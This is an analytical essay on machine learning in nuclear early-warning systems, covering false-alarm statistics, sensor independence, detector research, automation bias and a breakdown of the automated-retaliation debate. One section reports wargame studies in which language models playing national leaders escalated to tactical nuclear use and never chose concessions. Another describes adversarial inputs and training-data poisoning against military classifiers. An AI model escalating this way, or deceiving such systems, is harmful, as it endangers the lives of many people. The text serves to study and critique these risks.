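Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000, and a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, there would be an average of one attack and ten false alarms, so only about one alarm in 11 would be real.

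The exact formula, with p for the prior, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate, is

chance that an alarm is real = dp ÷ [dp + f(1 − p)]

which gives 0.0000099 ÷ 0.0001099, or 9 per cent. The sensor is wrong on very few days, but attacks are rarer still. One false alarm in 27 years would also be a much better record than NORAD's in 1979 and 1980.

Improving the detection rate hardly helps. A sensor that never missed an attack would raise the probability that an alarm is real only from 9.0 to 9.1 per cent. To raise it to 99 per cent with a single sensor, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in ten million days, or about one in 27,000 years.

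### What a second sensor adds

Adding a second sensor can achieve the same result far more easily. The calculation is simpler with odds, because each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by d ÷ f. For the first sensor this factor is 9,900, which turns odds of 1 to 100,000 into about 1 to 10. If the second sensor also detects 99 per cent of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, its factor is 990. When both sensors report an attack, the odds that it is real are about 98 to 1, or a probability of about 99 per cent.

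Multiplying the factors is valid only if the sensors err independently. On a day without an attack, a false alarm from one must not make a false alarm from the other any more likely:

chance that both are false = f₁ × f₂

If the second sensor instead repeats half of the first one's false alarms, its factor drops from 990 to about 2, and the crew learns very little from its agreement.

| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that the second repeats | Chance that the attack is real when both report it |
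|---|---|
| None, except by coincidence | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 49% |
| Half | 16% |

Even a small overlap between the sensors' errors makes simultaneous false alarms much more common, and testing each sensor separately would probably miss it. In the last row, the second sensor's overall false-alarm rate rises only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 950, but the extra errors all come on days when the first sensor is also wrong.

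Dual phenomenology relies on the independence of its two kinds of sensor, which shared computing can undermine. If the infrared and radar systems use the same tracking software, a bug may produce the same false track in each. If engineers train both classifiers on data from one simulator, both may learn its mistakes. A design fault in a chip that both systems use could affect them at the same time. All these cases would still satisfy a rule that requires two kinds of sensor.

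Combining data early creates a similar problem, because a network that merges data from two sensors gives one answer, which a crew can't count as two confirmations. *Beyond Feature Fusion* (2026) describes one such detector, which has spiking components and combines ordinary images with event-camera data. On standard photographs that the researchers had artificially overexposed, it scored 77.7 on a common accuracy measure, 5.5 points more than the best rival. That is an advantage in glare, although the test did not use infrared images.

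*Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, suggests that a future system for tracking hypersonic missiles might compare data from different kinds of sensors in space, rather than comparing infrared satellite data with ground radar data. This could give earlier confirmation, since ground radars detect such missiles late. But both kinds of sensors could then depend on the same satellites and data links. Designers can protect the sensors' independence by using separate software, training data and processors, and by comparing results only at the end, but this costs more and loses some of the accuracy gained by combining the data earlier.

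### A false alarm in a crisis

If the prior rises to 1 in 100 a day during a severe crisis, an alarm from the first sensor alone is 99 per cent likely to be real. The sensor is no more accurate, so the whole increase comes from what people believed before the alarm.

This reasoning is correct, and officers should take an alarm more seriously in a crisis, but false alarms can still happen then. At a rate of one per 10,000 days, the chance of at least one during a 30-day crisis is about 0.3 per cent. If one happens, everyone who calculates the probability correctly will be 99 per cent sure that an attack is under way when it is not.

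The calculation is also only as reliable as the prior, which is somebody's judgement, probably made quickly and from incomplete intelligence. If the prior should be 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, the alarm is about as likely to be false as real. The false-alarm rate may also rise in a crisis, because there are more military exercises and operators may relax their checks to report faster. With a prior of 1 in 100, a tenfold increase would lower the probability that the alarm is real from 99 per cent to 91.

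The most worrying effect is on alarms that the second sensor contradicts. Suppose the satellites report an attack and the radar, which should detect 99 per cent of attacks, shows nothing. On an ordinary day the chance that the attack is real falls to 0.1 per cent, and the crew can safely dismiss the alarm, but with the crisis prior it is 50 per cent. The lack of confirmation from other sensors helped to expose several of the Cold War false alarms, but in a bad enough crisis it might not show whether an alarm is real.

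Better intelligence can have the same effect as a crisis. Hruby and Miller describe a case in which a satellite detects a launch from a site where analysts have already seen preparations. Officers could then give leaders more time by sending an alert before other sensors confirm the launch, and correct the alert later if necessary. But if the preparations were for an exercise, or if software misread the images, the early alert would be based on one sensor and an inflated prior.

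### Eighty-two years without a false alarm

Before relying on an automated warning, a government would want proof that its false-alarm rate was as low as its makers claimed. If the true rate is f a day, the chance that a test of n independent days produces no false alarms is (1 − f)ⁿ. After such a test, testers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate that would have made that result less than 5 per cent likely. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the highest rate they cannot rule out is about 3/n.

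Testers would need 30,000 days without a false alarm, or about 82 years, to show that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000 a day. A single false alarm would extend the test to about 130 years. A lone sensor would need a rate of 1 in 10 million a day, which would take about 82,000 years to prove.

Shortcuts in testing help less than they seem to. Engineers can run new software on old recordings, but a ten-year archive without a false alarm shows only that the chance of one is below about 1 in 1,200 per day. Running ten satellites for a year provides less evidence than ten years of testing if all ten use the same software and see the same weather. Testers could measure two sensors separately and multiply their false-alarm rates, which would take decades instead of millennia, but this assumes that the sensors' errors are independent, which the testers would still need to prove. After each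 software change, the earlier test record may also no longer apply.

A simulator can produce a million days of data overnight, which is useful for finding bugs and may well reveal that a system is bad. But it can't establish that a system's false-alarm rate is very low in the real world, because it includes only the conditions its designers thought of. The Thule radar, for example, gave a false alarm when it picked up echoes from the moon. A simulator would have revealed this problem only if its designers had thought to include those echoes.

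### No recordings of a real attack

The detection rate is also hard to measure, since no nuclear missile attack has ever happened. Engineers have data from test launches, but a test usually involves very few missiles and takes place at a known site. A mass attack might involve nuclear explosions, damaged sensors and hundreds of overlapping plumes.

Hruby and Miller expect engineers to fill some of the gaps in the data with physical models of burning rocket fuel, especially for new missiles with few test flights. They note that there is little data on hypersonic missiles and, fortunately, little on failures of early-warning systems. Simulated failures would have to be constructed especially carefully. In their view, synthetic data cannot replace large amounts of real data, and methods for testing military AI were still at a very early stage in 2021.

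In a commentary for the European Leadership Network, Alice Saltini imagines a false alarm in 2029, during a war over Taiwan. The United States relies on a warning system that was trained on synthetic data and has detected every test launch. The system reports a barrage of submarine-launched missiles, a human operator has no time for further checks, and the United States launches a counterattack. A submarine drill combined with unusual atmospheric conditions probably caused the alarm.

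The story is fictional, but the system's users make a realistic statistical mistake. Its perfect record on test launches is evidence of a high detection rate, but they also treat it as evidence of a low false alarm rate, which it does not measure.

In *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, Tamburrini (2023) argues that even a classifier with plenty of data and good measured accuracy will sometimes be wrong, because its decisions are statistical. He concludes that people must check its results carefully, but warns that the checking could use up the time the software was supposed to save.

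### Infrared detectors in unfamiliar scenes

The closest public evidence on how such software behaves in unfamiliar conditions comes from research on finding very small objects in infrared images. The standard image collections differ greatly from a warning satellite's view of a missile plume, but both require picking out a few faint pixels from clutter.

In *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection*, Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) retrained 14 detectors and tested each on three image collections, two of which it had not trained on. Most did much worse on the unfamiliar collections. One detector, DNANet, found 91 per cent of targets in new images from its own collection and 85 per cent in another. The area it wrongly marked as a target rose from 14 to 121 millionths of the image, or from about one pixel per image to eight at the image size they used. False detections caused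 by background clutter were the most common type of error in locating targets.

These figures are shares of image area, so they can't be converted into alarms per day. A warning system would look for a spot that persists and moves like a missile, which would eliminate most false detections. But a camera taking 30 pictures a second produces 2.6 million a day. To keep false alarms to one in 10,000 days, the complete system could let through only one serious mistake in about 26 billion pictures.

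A detector can do better on an unfamiliar collection of images than on new images from the collection it was trained on. This happened when detectors trained on IRSTD1k were tested on SIRST. Pang and colleagues think this is because IRSTD1k includes difficult ground scenes with woods and buildings, while the two collections share many sky scenes. It therefore seems sensible to train a warning system on harder conditions than it will face, but nobody knows how hard the conditions of a real nuclear attack would be.

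Engineers can also design detectors for unfamiliar scenes. In *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat each image as a sum of waves and separate the waves' strength from their phase, which describes how they line up. Strength was similar across image collections, but phase differed, so they varied the phase during training to make the network depend on it less. They also made two other changes. With these changes, when one detector was tested on a collection it had not seen, the area it falsely flagged fell from 112 to 42 millionths of the total, and its detection rate rose from 87 to 90 per cent.

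This is the best evidence in this research that machine learning can reduce false detections without missing more targets, but the improved detector still marked nearly three false pixels per image. Fu and colleagues found that older methods with hand-written rules coped with changes of scene but produced many false alarms and missed many targets everywhere. More varied training data does not guarantee success. In *Rethinking Generalizable Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025), one well-known network trained on several datasets still produced extensive false detections.

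Noise can also cause the opposite failure, in which a detector misses real targets. *Lightweight Deep Unfolding Networks with Enhanced Robustness for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) describes tests with "salt-and-pepper" noise, which turns random pixels black or white, much as faulty pixels or radiation might. Three existing detectors stopped finding targets at a certain noise level, while the paper's own detector continued to work well. A sudden loss of detection is dangerous in a warning system because operators would see the same blank screen whether the sky was empty or the software had failed.

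### How far to trust a confidence score

Many detectors attach a confidence score to each detection. If the scores are well calibrated, detections with a score of 90 per cent are right nine times out of ten. Such scores could help a crew tell a doubtful signal from a clear one, but they are hard to calibrate for tiny targets.

*Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) reports on a detector that looks for people in infrared drone images, where each person fills on average 0.09 per cent of the picture. One calibration method made the detector's scores less accurate than no calibration. It judged a detection by how much the predicted box overlapped the true one, so it treated good detections of tiny targets as bad ones. By the usual measure, a box that is off by one pixel still overlaps by 94 per cent if it is 30 pixels wide and high, but by only 50 per cent if it is three pixels wide and high. A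 measure better suited to small objects reduced the error in the scores, and a further correction after training reduced it again.

Spiking networks may offer another way to measure uncertainty. *Stochastic Spiking Neuron Based SNN Can be Inherently Bayesian* (2026) describes neurons that fire partly at random, so repeated runs on the same input can give different answers, and disagreement between the runs indicates uncertainty. A network with two layers of 400 neurons reached 99.1 per cent accuracy with 40 runs and 99.0 per cent with two. Its probabilities were also better than those of comparable networks. The networks were small and did not process infrared warning data. Random firing would also conflict with a requirement for deterministic outputs like the one in AFRL's radar call.

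Even a well-calibrated detector's score has to be combined with the prior probability of an attack. A detector might be perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the examples are attacks, and give a signal a score of 99 per cent. Because the odds in the test set are even, that score means the signal multiplies the odds of an attack by 99. On an ordinary day, when the prior is 1 in 100,000, the same signal means a 0.1 per cent chance of attack, so a screen that displayed "99 per cent" would be badly misleading.

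### Deliberate deception

All these calculations treat errors as accidents. An enemy who can cause an error can also choose when it happens, and may try to fool both sensors at once. A long record without false alarms is weak evidence that the system would withstand such an attempt, because perhaps nobody tried to deceive it during that time.

Researchers have known for over a decade that small, carefully chosen changes to an input can make a neural network misclassify it. In Tamburrini's examples, one network classified a school bus as an ostrich, and another classified a model turtle as a rifle. An attacker can also corrupt the training data, which Hruby and Miller note is often hard to detect until the system makes a mistake. They suggest that an enemy might use deception to hide a launch, or that a third party might fake one as a diversion.

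In *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, Avin and Amadae (2019) explain that learned behaviour is harder to secure than written rules because a developer can read and check the rules but cannot examine what a network has learned to the same degree. They also describe how a hostile state might try to supply components for its rival's military systems. A compromised part shared by several sensors would defeat dual phenomenology even if the sensors detected attacks by different physical means.

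The danger is easy to exaggerate, because changing a few pixels in a laboratory is much simpler than changing what a satellite sees from orbit, and warning networks are hard to break into. It would still be unwise to assume spiking networks are safer. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) found that one type of spiking network resisted attacks surprisingly well without added defences, but another did not. Greater resistance also came with lower accuracy on normal inputs.

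Some apparent resistance may come from weak tests. To find a harmful change, testers usually calculate how the output responds to small changes in the input. For spiking networks they have to approximate this response, as in surrogate-gradient training. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that the usual approximation can produce ineffective attacks and "a false sense of security". The paper's tests use several approximations until one succeeds, which better models a determined enemy.

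### What machine learning could fix

Supporters of AI in early warning have a good reply to some of these concerns. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose report Tamburrini quotes, recommended combining sensors to "validate single sensor detections and potentially eliminate false detections". Hruby and Miller think a well-trained system could distinguish missiles from other objects and noise better and faster than people can. They also think machine learning could diagnose faulty sensors, perhaps by recognising patterns in their errors.

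If better software cut the first sensor's false-alarm rate tenfold, to 1 in 100,000 a day, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 9 to 50 per cent. The software would do this mainly by producing fewer false tracks from clouds, glare, noise and harmless objects, provided the training data included similar cases. Monitoring software could also identify a failing detector.

Better software would do much less about false alarms caused by realistic test data on a live display, a launch notice that never reaches the crew, or an enemy's deception. If such causes accounted for a fifth of false alarms, software that eliminated all the others would cut the rate only to a fifth, and the chance that an alarm was real would be 33 per cent. Reducing false alarms further would require better procedures and independent sensors.

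Suppressing false alarms can also suppress true ones. Software trained to classify strange readings as sensor faults might classify the first signs of an attack the same way, when sensors could be failing because someone was destroying them. Designers can limit this danger by having the software flag a suspected fault while leaving the original data on the screen, but the crew would then have to decide whether to believe the sensor or the software.

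## AI in warning centres and its effect on human judgement

The US Space Force has been paying for software that would give its warning crews this choice every day. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reports that Space Force staff track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. That works out at about five real events a month. The false alarms are mostly stray tracks. Somebody has to look at each one, though crews presumably dismiss nearly all of them without telling anyone senior.

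### Software that removes false tracks

The defence company Northrop Grumman has been developing a program called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning for the SBIRS satellites. It examines dozens of features of each track, including the object's motion, speed and altitude, to classify the track as real or false. The idea won $3 million in a competition run by the Space Force, which planned to have the software in use by March 2025.

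In a study of more than 100,000 tracks, Sodders writes, the method could remove 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding any real event. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems*, a page for customers, gives a more modest 70 per cent. Applied to the monthly figures, the two claims give:

| | False tracks a month | False tracks for each real event |
|---|---|---|
| Without the software | About 6,500 | 1,200 |
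| With a 70% cut | About 1,950 | 360 |
| With an 80% cut | About 1,300 | 240 |

Crews would deal with about 43 false tracks a day instead of 216, but they would still see hundreds of false tracks for every missile.

The claim that the software lost no real events is harder to judge, because Sodders does not say how many of the 100,000 tracks were real. If the proportion was the same as in daily work, about 83 were. By the rule used earlier for false alarms, the true miss rate could still be 3 or 4 per cent even if the software caught all 83. The study may well have included far more real launches, which would make the result stronger, but none of them was a nuclear attack.

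Descriptions of the software also differ on whether operators would see a track that it classifies as false. Sodders writes of reducing the false events "presented to operators", which suggests that crews would never see them. John Stengel, a Northrop Grumman director, told the defence news site C4ISRNET that the system would mark a track as doubtful and still show it to the operator, who would decide. He added that he had never heard of anyone replacing the human in this work.

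If an AI system hides a track from crews, they cannot correct its mistakes about that track. Marking the track instead lets them check it, but marking saves time only once crews trust the mark enough to stop checking. Most of the benefit and most of the danger come from crews not examining tracks themselves.

Stengel expects the problem to grow, because more sensitive sensors pick up more false tracks. He also says engineers will have to update the training data as new foreign weapons appear.

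There seems to be no public information on whether the software entered service on schedule. In September 2025, the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted new data-processing software for FORGE, the surrounding ground system. Space Operations Command says the new software improves speed, accuracy and resistance to cyberattack.

### Recognising hypersonic missiles

Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way, so a computer cannot predict where they will land simply by extending their early path. SpaceNews reports that the Space Development Agency, which is building the low-orbit tracking satellites, gave the California company EpiSci a two-year, $1.6 million contract to use AI to find and track such missiles in satellite data.

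One difficulty is tracking a target across satellites, because a satellite in low orbit soon loses sight of it and the next one has to recognise the same object among airliners and other traffic. EpiSci planned to start with simulated video from one satellite and gradually add others, using simulators belonging to Raytheon, an investor in the company. This is a sensible way to develop software, but success would mainly show that the software can find missiles in Raytheon's simulations.

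A second effort, called TRACE, focuses on large missile raids. According to Inside Defense, the agency wrote in its notice that the chance of recognising missiles "drops significantly" when dozens of them manoeuvre in tight formation against a cluttered, low-contrast background. The agency wants small companies to build a simulation, then a tested algorithm, and finally a version to fly, possibly on satellites due for launch in late 2026. The algorithm must not use too much of the satellite's power or computing capacity.

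Both projects concern the assessment stage, and neither would tell leaders whether a missile carries a nuclear warhead.

### One picture from many sources

The most ambitious project comes from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes the unit's call for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine", with proposals due on 24 September 2026. The software would combine live video, satellite images, radar and classified intelligence reports into a single, constantly updated account of threats. It would have to display new data within five seconds of arrival, and preferably within two.

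The Unit also wants the software to predict how threats will behave and to find relationships that human analysts would miss. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) adds that the software must work on degraded data, distinguish closely spaced objects, and store several years of records. Investigators could use those records to reconstruct what a crew saw before a mistake.

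The output would be alerts with confidence scores, for "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". With an analyst in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the process goes ahead unless the person supervising it stops it. An automated workflow runs without a person. The call also asks for direct links to other machines, to drive automated command-and-control workflows.

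An automated workflow might only point a second sensor at a suspicious object, and much of the coverage concerns battlefield missile defence, where crews have to ration scarce interceptors. This should therefore not be read as a plan for automated nuclear launch. But the call covers missile threats in general, and a customer could switch between the three arrangements by changing a setting. Keeping people involved in nuclear warning would require a rule about that setting as well as a promise about launch.

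### What Strategic Command has said

General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told Congress in 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions and that people would keep the authority to make them. That policy rules out a machine that orders a launch, but it allows AI to do nearly everything at the assessment and advice stages.

The work does not seem to be urgent. In an interview with War on the Rocks (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, say that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They mention protecting NC3 networks from cyberattack as one area where nuclear work continues. Scharre and Depp see both opportunities and risks in nuclear AI, so their judgement that it is moving slowly is not simply dismissive.

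The details that would settle most arguments are secret or undecided. It is not publicly known whether a classifier's confidence score would ever be read out in a threat conference, who could change the threshold at which the software drops a track, or what an officer must do to overrule the software. It is also unclear whether the president would be told that software had filtered the data.

### Whether leaders would get more time

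The case for these tools is strongest where crews have more data than they can read. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) argues that analysts may be unable to work through the growing volume of satellite, radar and intelligence data quickly enough in a crisis. Software could gather the relevant data and help rule out false alarms, leaving leaders better informed.

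How much time software would save depends on which step of the warning process it speeds up. Suppose a crew working alone takes four minutes after launch to decide that a plume belongs to an intercontinental missile, and software takes one. Radar contact would still come at about minute ten, and the deadline for a decision would still be minute 25. All three minutes saved would come before radar could confirm or contradict the first detection.

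Officers could use those minutes to find the president, connect the call and explain the options before radar contact, leaving the full 15 minutes afterwards for deliberation. Three extra minutes would be a large gain for a submarine-launched missile, since the earlier estimate left only five to ten minutes for everything.

But the same three minutes also allow an earlier decision than was possible before, based on infrared evidence alone. A president who hears at minute two that an attack is very likely, and who fears losing the missile silos or being killed, may not want to wait until minute ten. The software would then have led to an earlier decision, made with less information.

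Experience in conventional war suggests that armed forces use the time they save to carry out more strikes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, an American program that finds and prioritises targets. Before 2026, an army corps using it needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly gave commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period.

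That precedent is less damning than it looks. The purpose of speed in targeting is to hit targets before they move. In nuclear warning, the enemy's missiles set the deadline for launching, and a launch ten minutes before that deadline has no advantage over one a minute before, as long as the order gets through.

Military institutions don't always separate the two, however. In a call for new command software, the Defense Innovation Unit describes the lag between observing and acting as a vulnerability, made worse by adversaries who use AI to "compress decision timelines". The software would serve all 13 of the Space Force's mission deltas (its main operating units), including one that runs missile warning. None of this concerns a nuclear launch, but a warning crew that trains on such a system will learn that it's better to act faster.

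Faster assessment also carries a longer-term risk because it makes launch on warning look more workable. A government might then keep a posture that it would otherwise have abandoned as too hurried.

Software alone can't determine how the saved minutes are used. If procedures let a single-sensor alert bring people to the telephone but not open a nuclear decision conference, people would use the time to deliberate. Without such a rule, whoever in the chain was most anxious to act would decide how to use it.

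### A picture that somebody has already filtered

Agahi's main reservation is that software may be good at detecting a launch but may lack the political and military context needed to decide whether it is a threat. Citing a 2025 paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, she warns that AI assessments could influence decisions without accounting for important information or uncertainty.

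This can happen without any error by the crew. If satellites pick up five tracks from a missile field, the software might remove three as probably false and show the other two with a confidence of 97 per cent. An officer who asks, as Petrov did in 1983, whether anyone would start a war with so few missiles is then relying on a count produced by the software's filtering. If all five tracks were real, or all five were glare, the officer has lost the best clue, which was the original number of tracks.

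In 1979 and 1980, officers recognised the false alarms largely because different displays showed conflicting information. Software that reconciles radar, infrared and intelligence reports before anyone sees them would make the screen clearer but could hide such conflicts. Designers could avoid this by showing the separate readings beside the combined one and marking how many tracks the software had removed, but crews would then have more to read, which the software was supposed to prevent.

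### Automation bias and its opposite

Whether people would catch a bad assessment depends on how they treat advice from machines. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, define automation bias as relying on an AI aid more than its reliability justifies. Kahn and colleagues divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice. In a warning centre, staff would make an error of omission if they missed an attack because the software had filtered it out, and an error of commission if they reported an attack because of a false alert.

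Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement when the evidence favours the machine.

Horowitz and Kahn tested both on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person had to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's armed forces or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds to answer and some or all of the aircraft's features obscured. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had finished training.

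People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When advisers had "extensive testing and training", people followed the human analyst more often than the AI. When advisers were still in training, people followed the AI more often, perhaps because they expected a partly trained person to perform worse than a partly trained machine. People also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, and slightly less often if they had done well during practice.

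Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it into one index of experience, then estimated how likely people at each level were to change their answer on an algorithm's advice.

| Measure of experience | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Use of AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
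| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI relied on it most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they understand. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course on a new warning tool could make its users too trusting.

The study counts a switch the same way whether the advice was right or wrong, so it measures reliance better than error. Changing a wrong answer on good advice is sensible. The differences were only a few percentage points, and no lives depended on the answers. Unlike the participants, a warning crew has minutes rather than seconds to decide, colleagues to consult and long training.

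Kahn and colleagues studied what difference military training makes. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets showed less bias in either direction. This is encouraging, although the researchers say they cannot prove that training was the reason. The cadets volunteered, and the public had done the task at least two years earlier, before many people had used a chatbot. Doing the task in a classroom is also very different from working a night shift at NORAD.

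Kahn and colleagues quote an older review, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If a warning classifier correctly dismissed false tracks for years, its operators would learn not to check it, and they might be least prepared to catch a mistake when its record was best.

### Vincennes and Patriot

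People can err by rejecting a machine's correct assessment as well as by accepting a wrong one. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead.

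It may be a slight overstatement to say that Aegis correctly identified the airliner. The US Navy's investigation found that the system had recorded the aircraft climbing while members of the crew reported it descending towards the ship. Even so, accurate information was available on the ship, and people who expected an attack misread it.

The Patriot air-defence system failed in nearly the opposite way during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when its batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in two accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe failures in the automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They also blame human failures, including an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. This practice made crews unlikely to intervene, although they had the authority to do so.

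Requiring a person in the loop would not by itself have prevented either accident, since people were already involved in both. The remedies also conflict. Training crews to distrust the machine might have saved the aircraft in 2003 but would not have helped the airliner, while training them to trust it could have had the reverse effect.

*Vincennes* may be the more useful comparison for nuclear warning. In a severe crisis, the software might correctly classify a track as false, and officers who had been expecting an attack for days might overrule it. They would easily find a reason, such as "the filter has never seen this weapon". Most discussion of automation is about the opposite case, in which software reports an attack and people believe it.

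Neither case closely matches nuclear warning, because both crews had to judge a single aircraft within minutes and could fire on their own authority, while a nuclear warning passes through several command posts before it reaches the president. The extra posts help only if their officers see different data. If they are all looking at the output of the same program, they may all make the same mistake.

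### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Other experiments concern the advice stage. They give large language models, the technology behind chatbots, the role of a national leader and record what they choose. In an early example from 2024, Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries and found that several of the models tended to escalate. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. According to the summary in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were easily swayed by the scenario's wording.

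Payne, of King's College London, ran a longer test with three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers, and each model played once against itself, totalling 21 games and 329 turns. Some scenarios had a deadline and others did not.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options described only in words. Payne scored these options from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for an all-out nuclear exchange. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a choice with a more aggressive one, and it told only the side that had the accident.

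The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each of four levels. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so one appearance equals about 7 percentage points.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
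| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The bottom row of the table includes both accidental and deliberate all-out war. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. It chose lesser options, scored at 950 and 725, and the accident rule raised both to 1,000. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately in its single case.

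No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. Their mildest move was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Nuclear threats worked poorly. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The median of its highest score per game rose from 175 to 900. Payne suspects that training the model to give answers people approve of had made it less likely to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat overrode this effect. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

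This finding is the most relevant to nuclear warning, where there is always a deadline. A model that seemed cautious in tests without a deadline might give very different advice with 15 minutes left. The evidence for the deadline effect is imperfect because the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, such as whether a regime's survival was at stake. Payne says he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of these other differences.

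The high rates of nuclear use are a weaker guide to the advice models would give in a real crisis. Every game had a winner, and most ended in a knockout, so the rules rewarded pressing on. The instructions gave one side a risk-tolerant leader, and one scenario told the aggressor that the opportunity might not come again. A model playing a game also doesn't have to care about surviving afterwards, as real leaders do. No people played the same games, so it is impossible to say how much of the aggression came from the models and how much from the game. Payne writes that "no one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions".

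### Why these results say little about sensor software

Northrop Grumman's classifier receives measurements such as speed and altitude and returns a label. It has no opponent, list of military options or position to defend, so it cannot choose to escalate. Combining the two kinds of evidence therefore does not show that AI in a warning centre would push for nuclear war. The classifier's possible mistakes are missed launches and false alarms.

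The experiments say even less about neuromorphic chips, because moving a network to a different kind of chip barely changes its answers.

The results would matter if staff used a language model to summarise intelligence or draft options for the president. The first use is plausible because the Defense Innovation Unit's project calls for software that combines classified reports with radar and satellite data, and a bidder might well use a language model to summarise the reports. Such a model would never choose a strike, but it might describe an ambiguous troop movement as preparation for one. An officer who read that description beside a doubtful infrared track would have a reason to believe the track. Testing the classifier and the language model separately would not reveal this effect, so testers would have to watch crews use the whole system under time pressure, with some of the warnings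 false.

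## Automated retaliation and the case for and against it

Under automated retaliation, a machine would order or carry out a strike once preset conditions held, and people would have little or no part in the decision to launch. The debate is mostly about Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built and Russia still operates, and an American counterpart that two deterrence specialists proposed in 2019. People often confuse automated retaliation with three other ways of ensuring that a country can strike back.

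| Arrangement | When the leader decides | What triggers the launch | Who can still hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | During the attack, before any explosion | The leader's order | The leader |
| Delegated authority | In advance, in general terms | An officer's judgement that the agreed circumstances have arisen | The officer |
| Sealed orders | In advance, in writing | An officer's conclusion that the government has gone | The officer, by disobeying |
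| Automated retaliation | In advance, by switching the system on | Sensor readings that match the preset conditions | Possibly nobody |

In the 1950s, President Eisenhower authorized some American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left them unable to reach him. In Britain, each new prime minister writes sealed orders, known as "letters of last resort", telling the commanders of the country's missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay in safes on board.

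A single system could combine launch on warning, which concerns when to launch, with automation, which concerns who or what makes the decision.

### How Perimeter works

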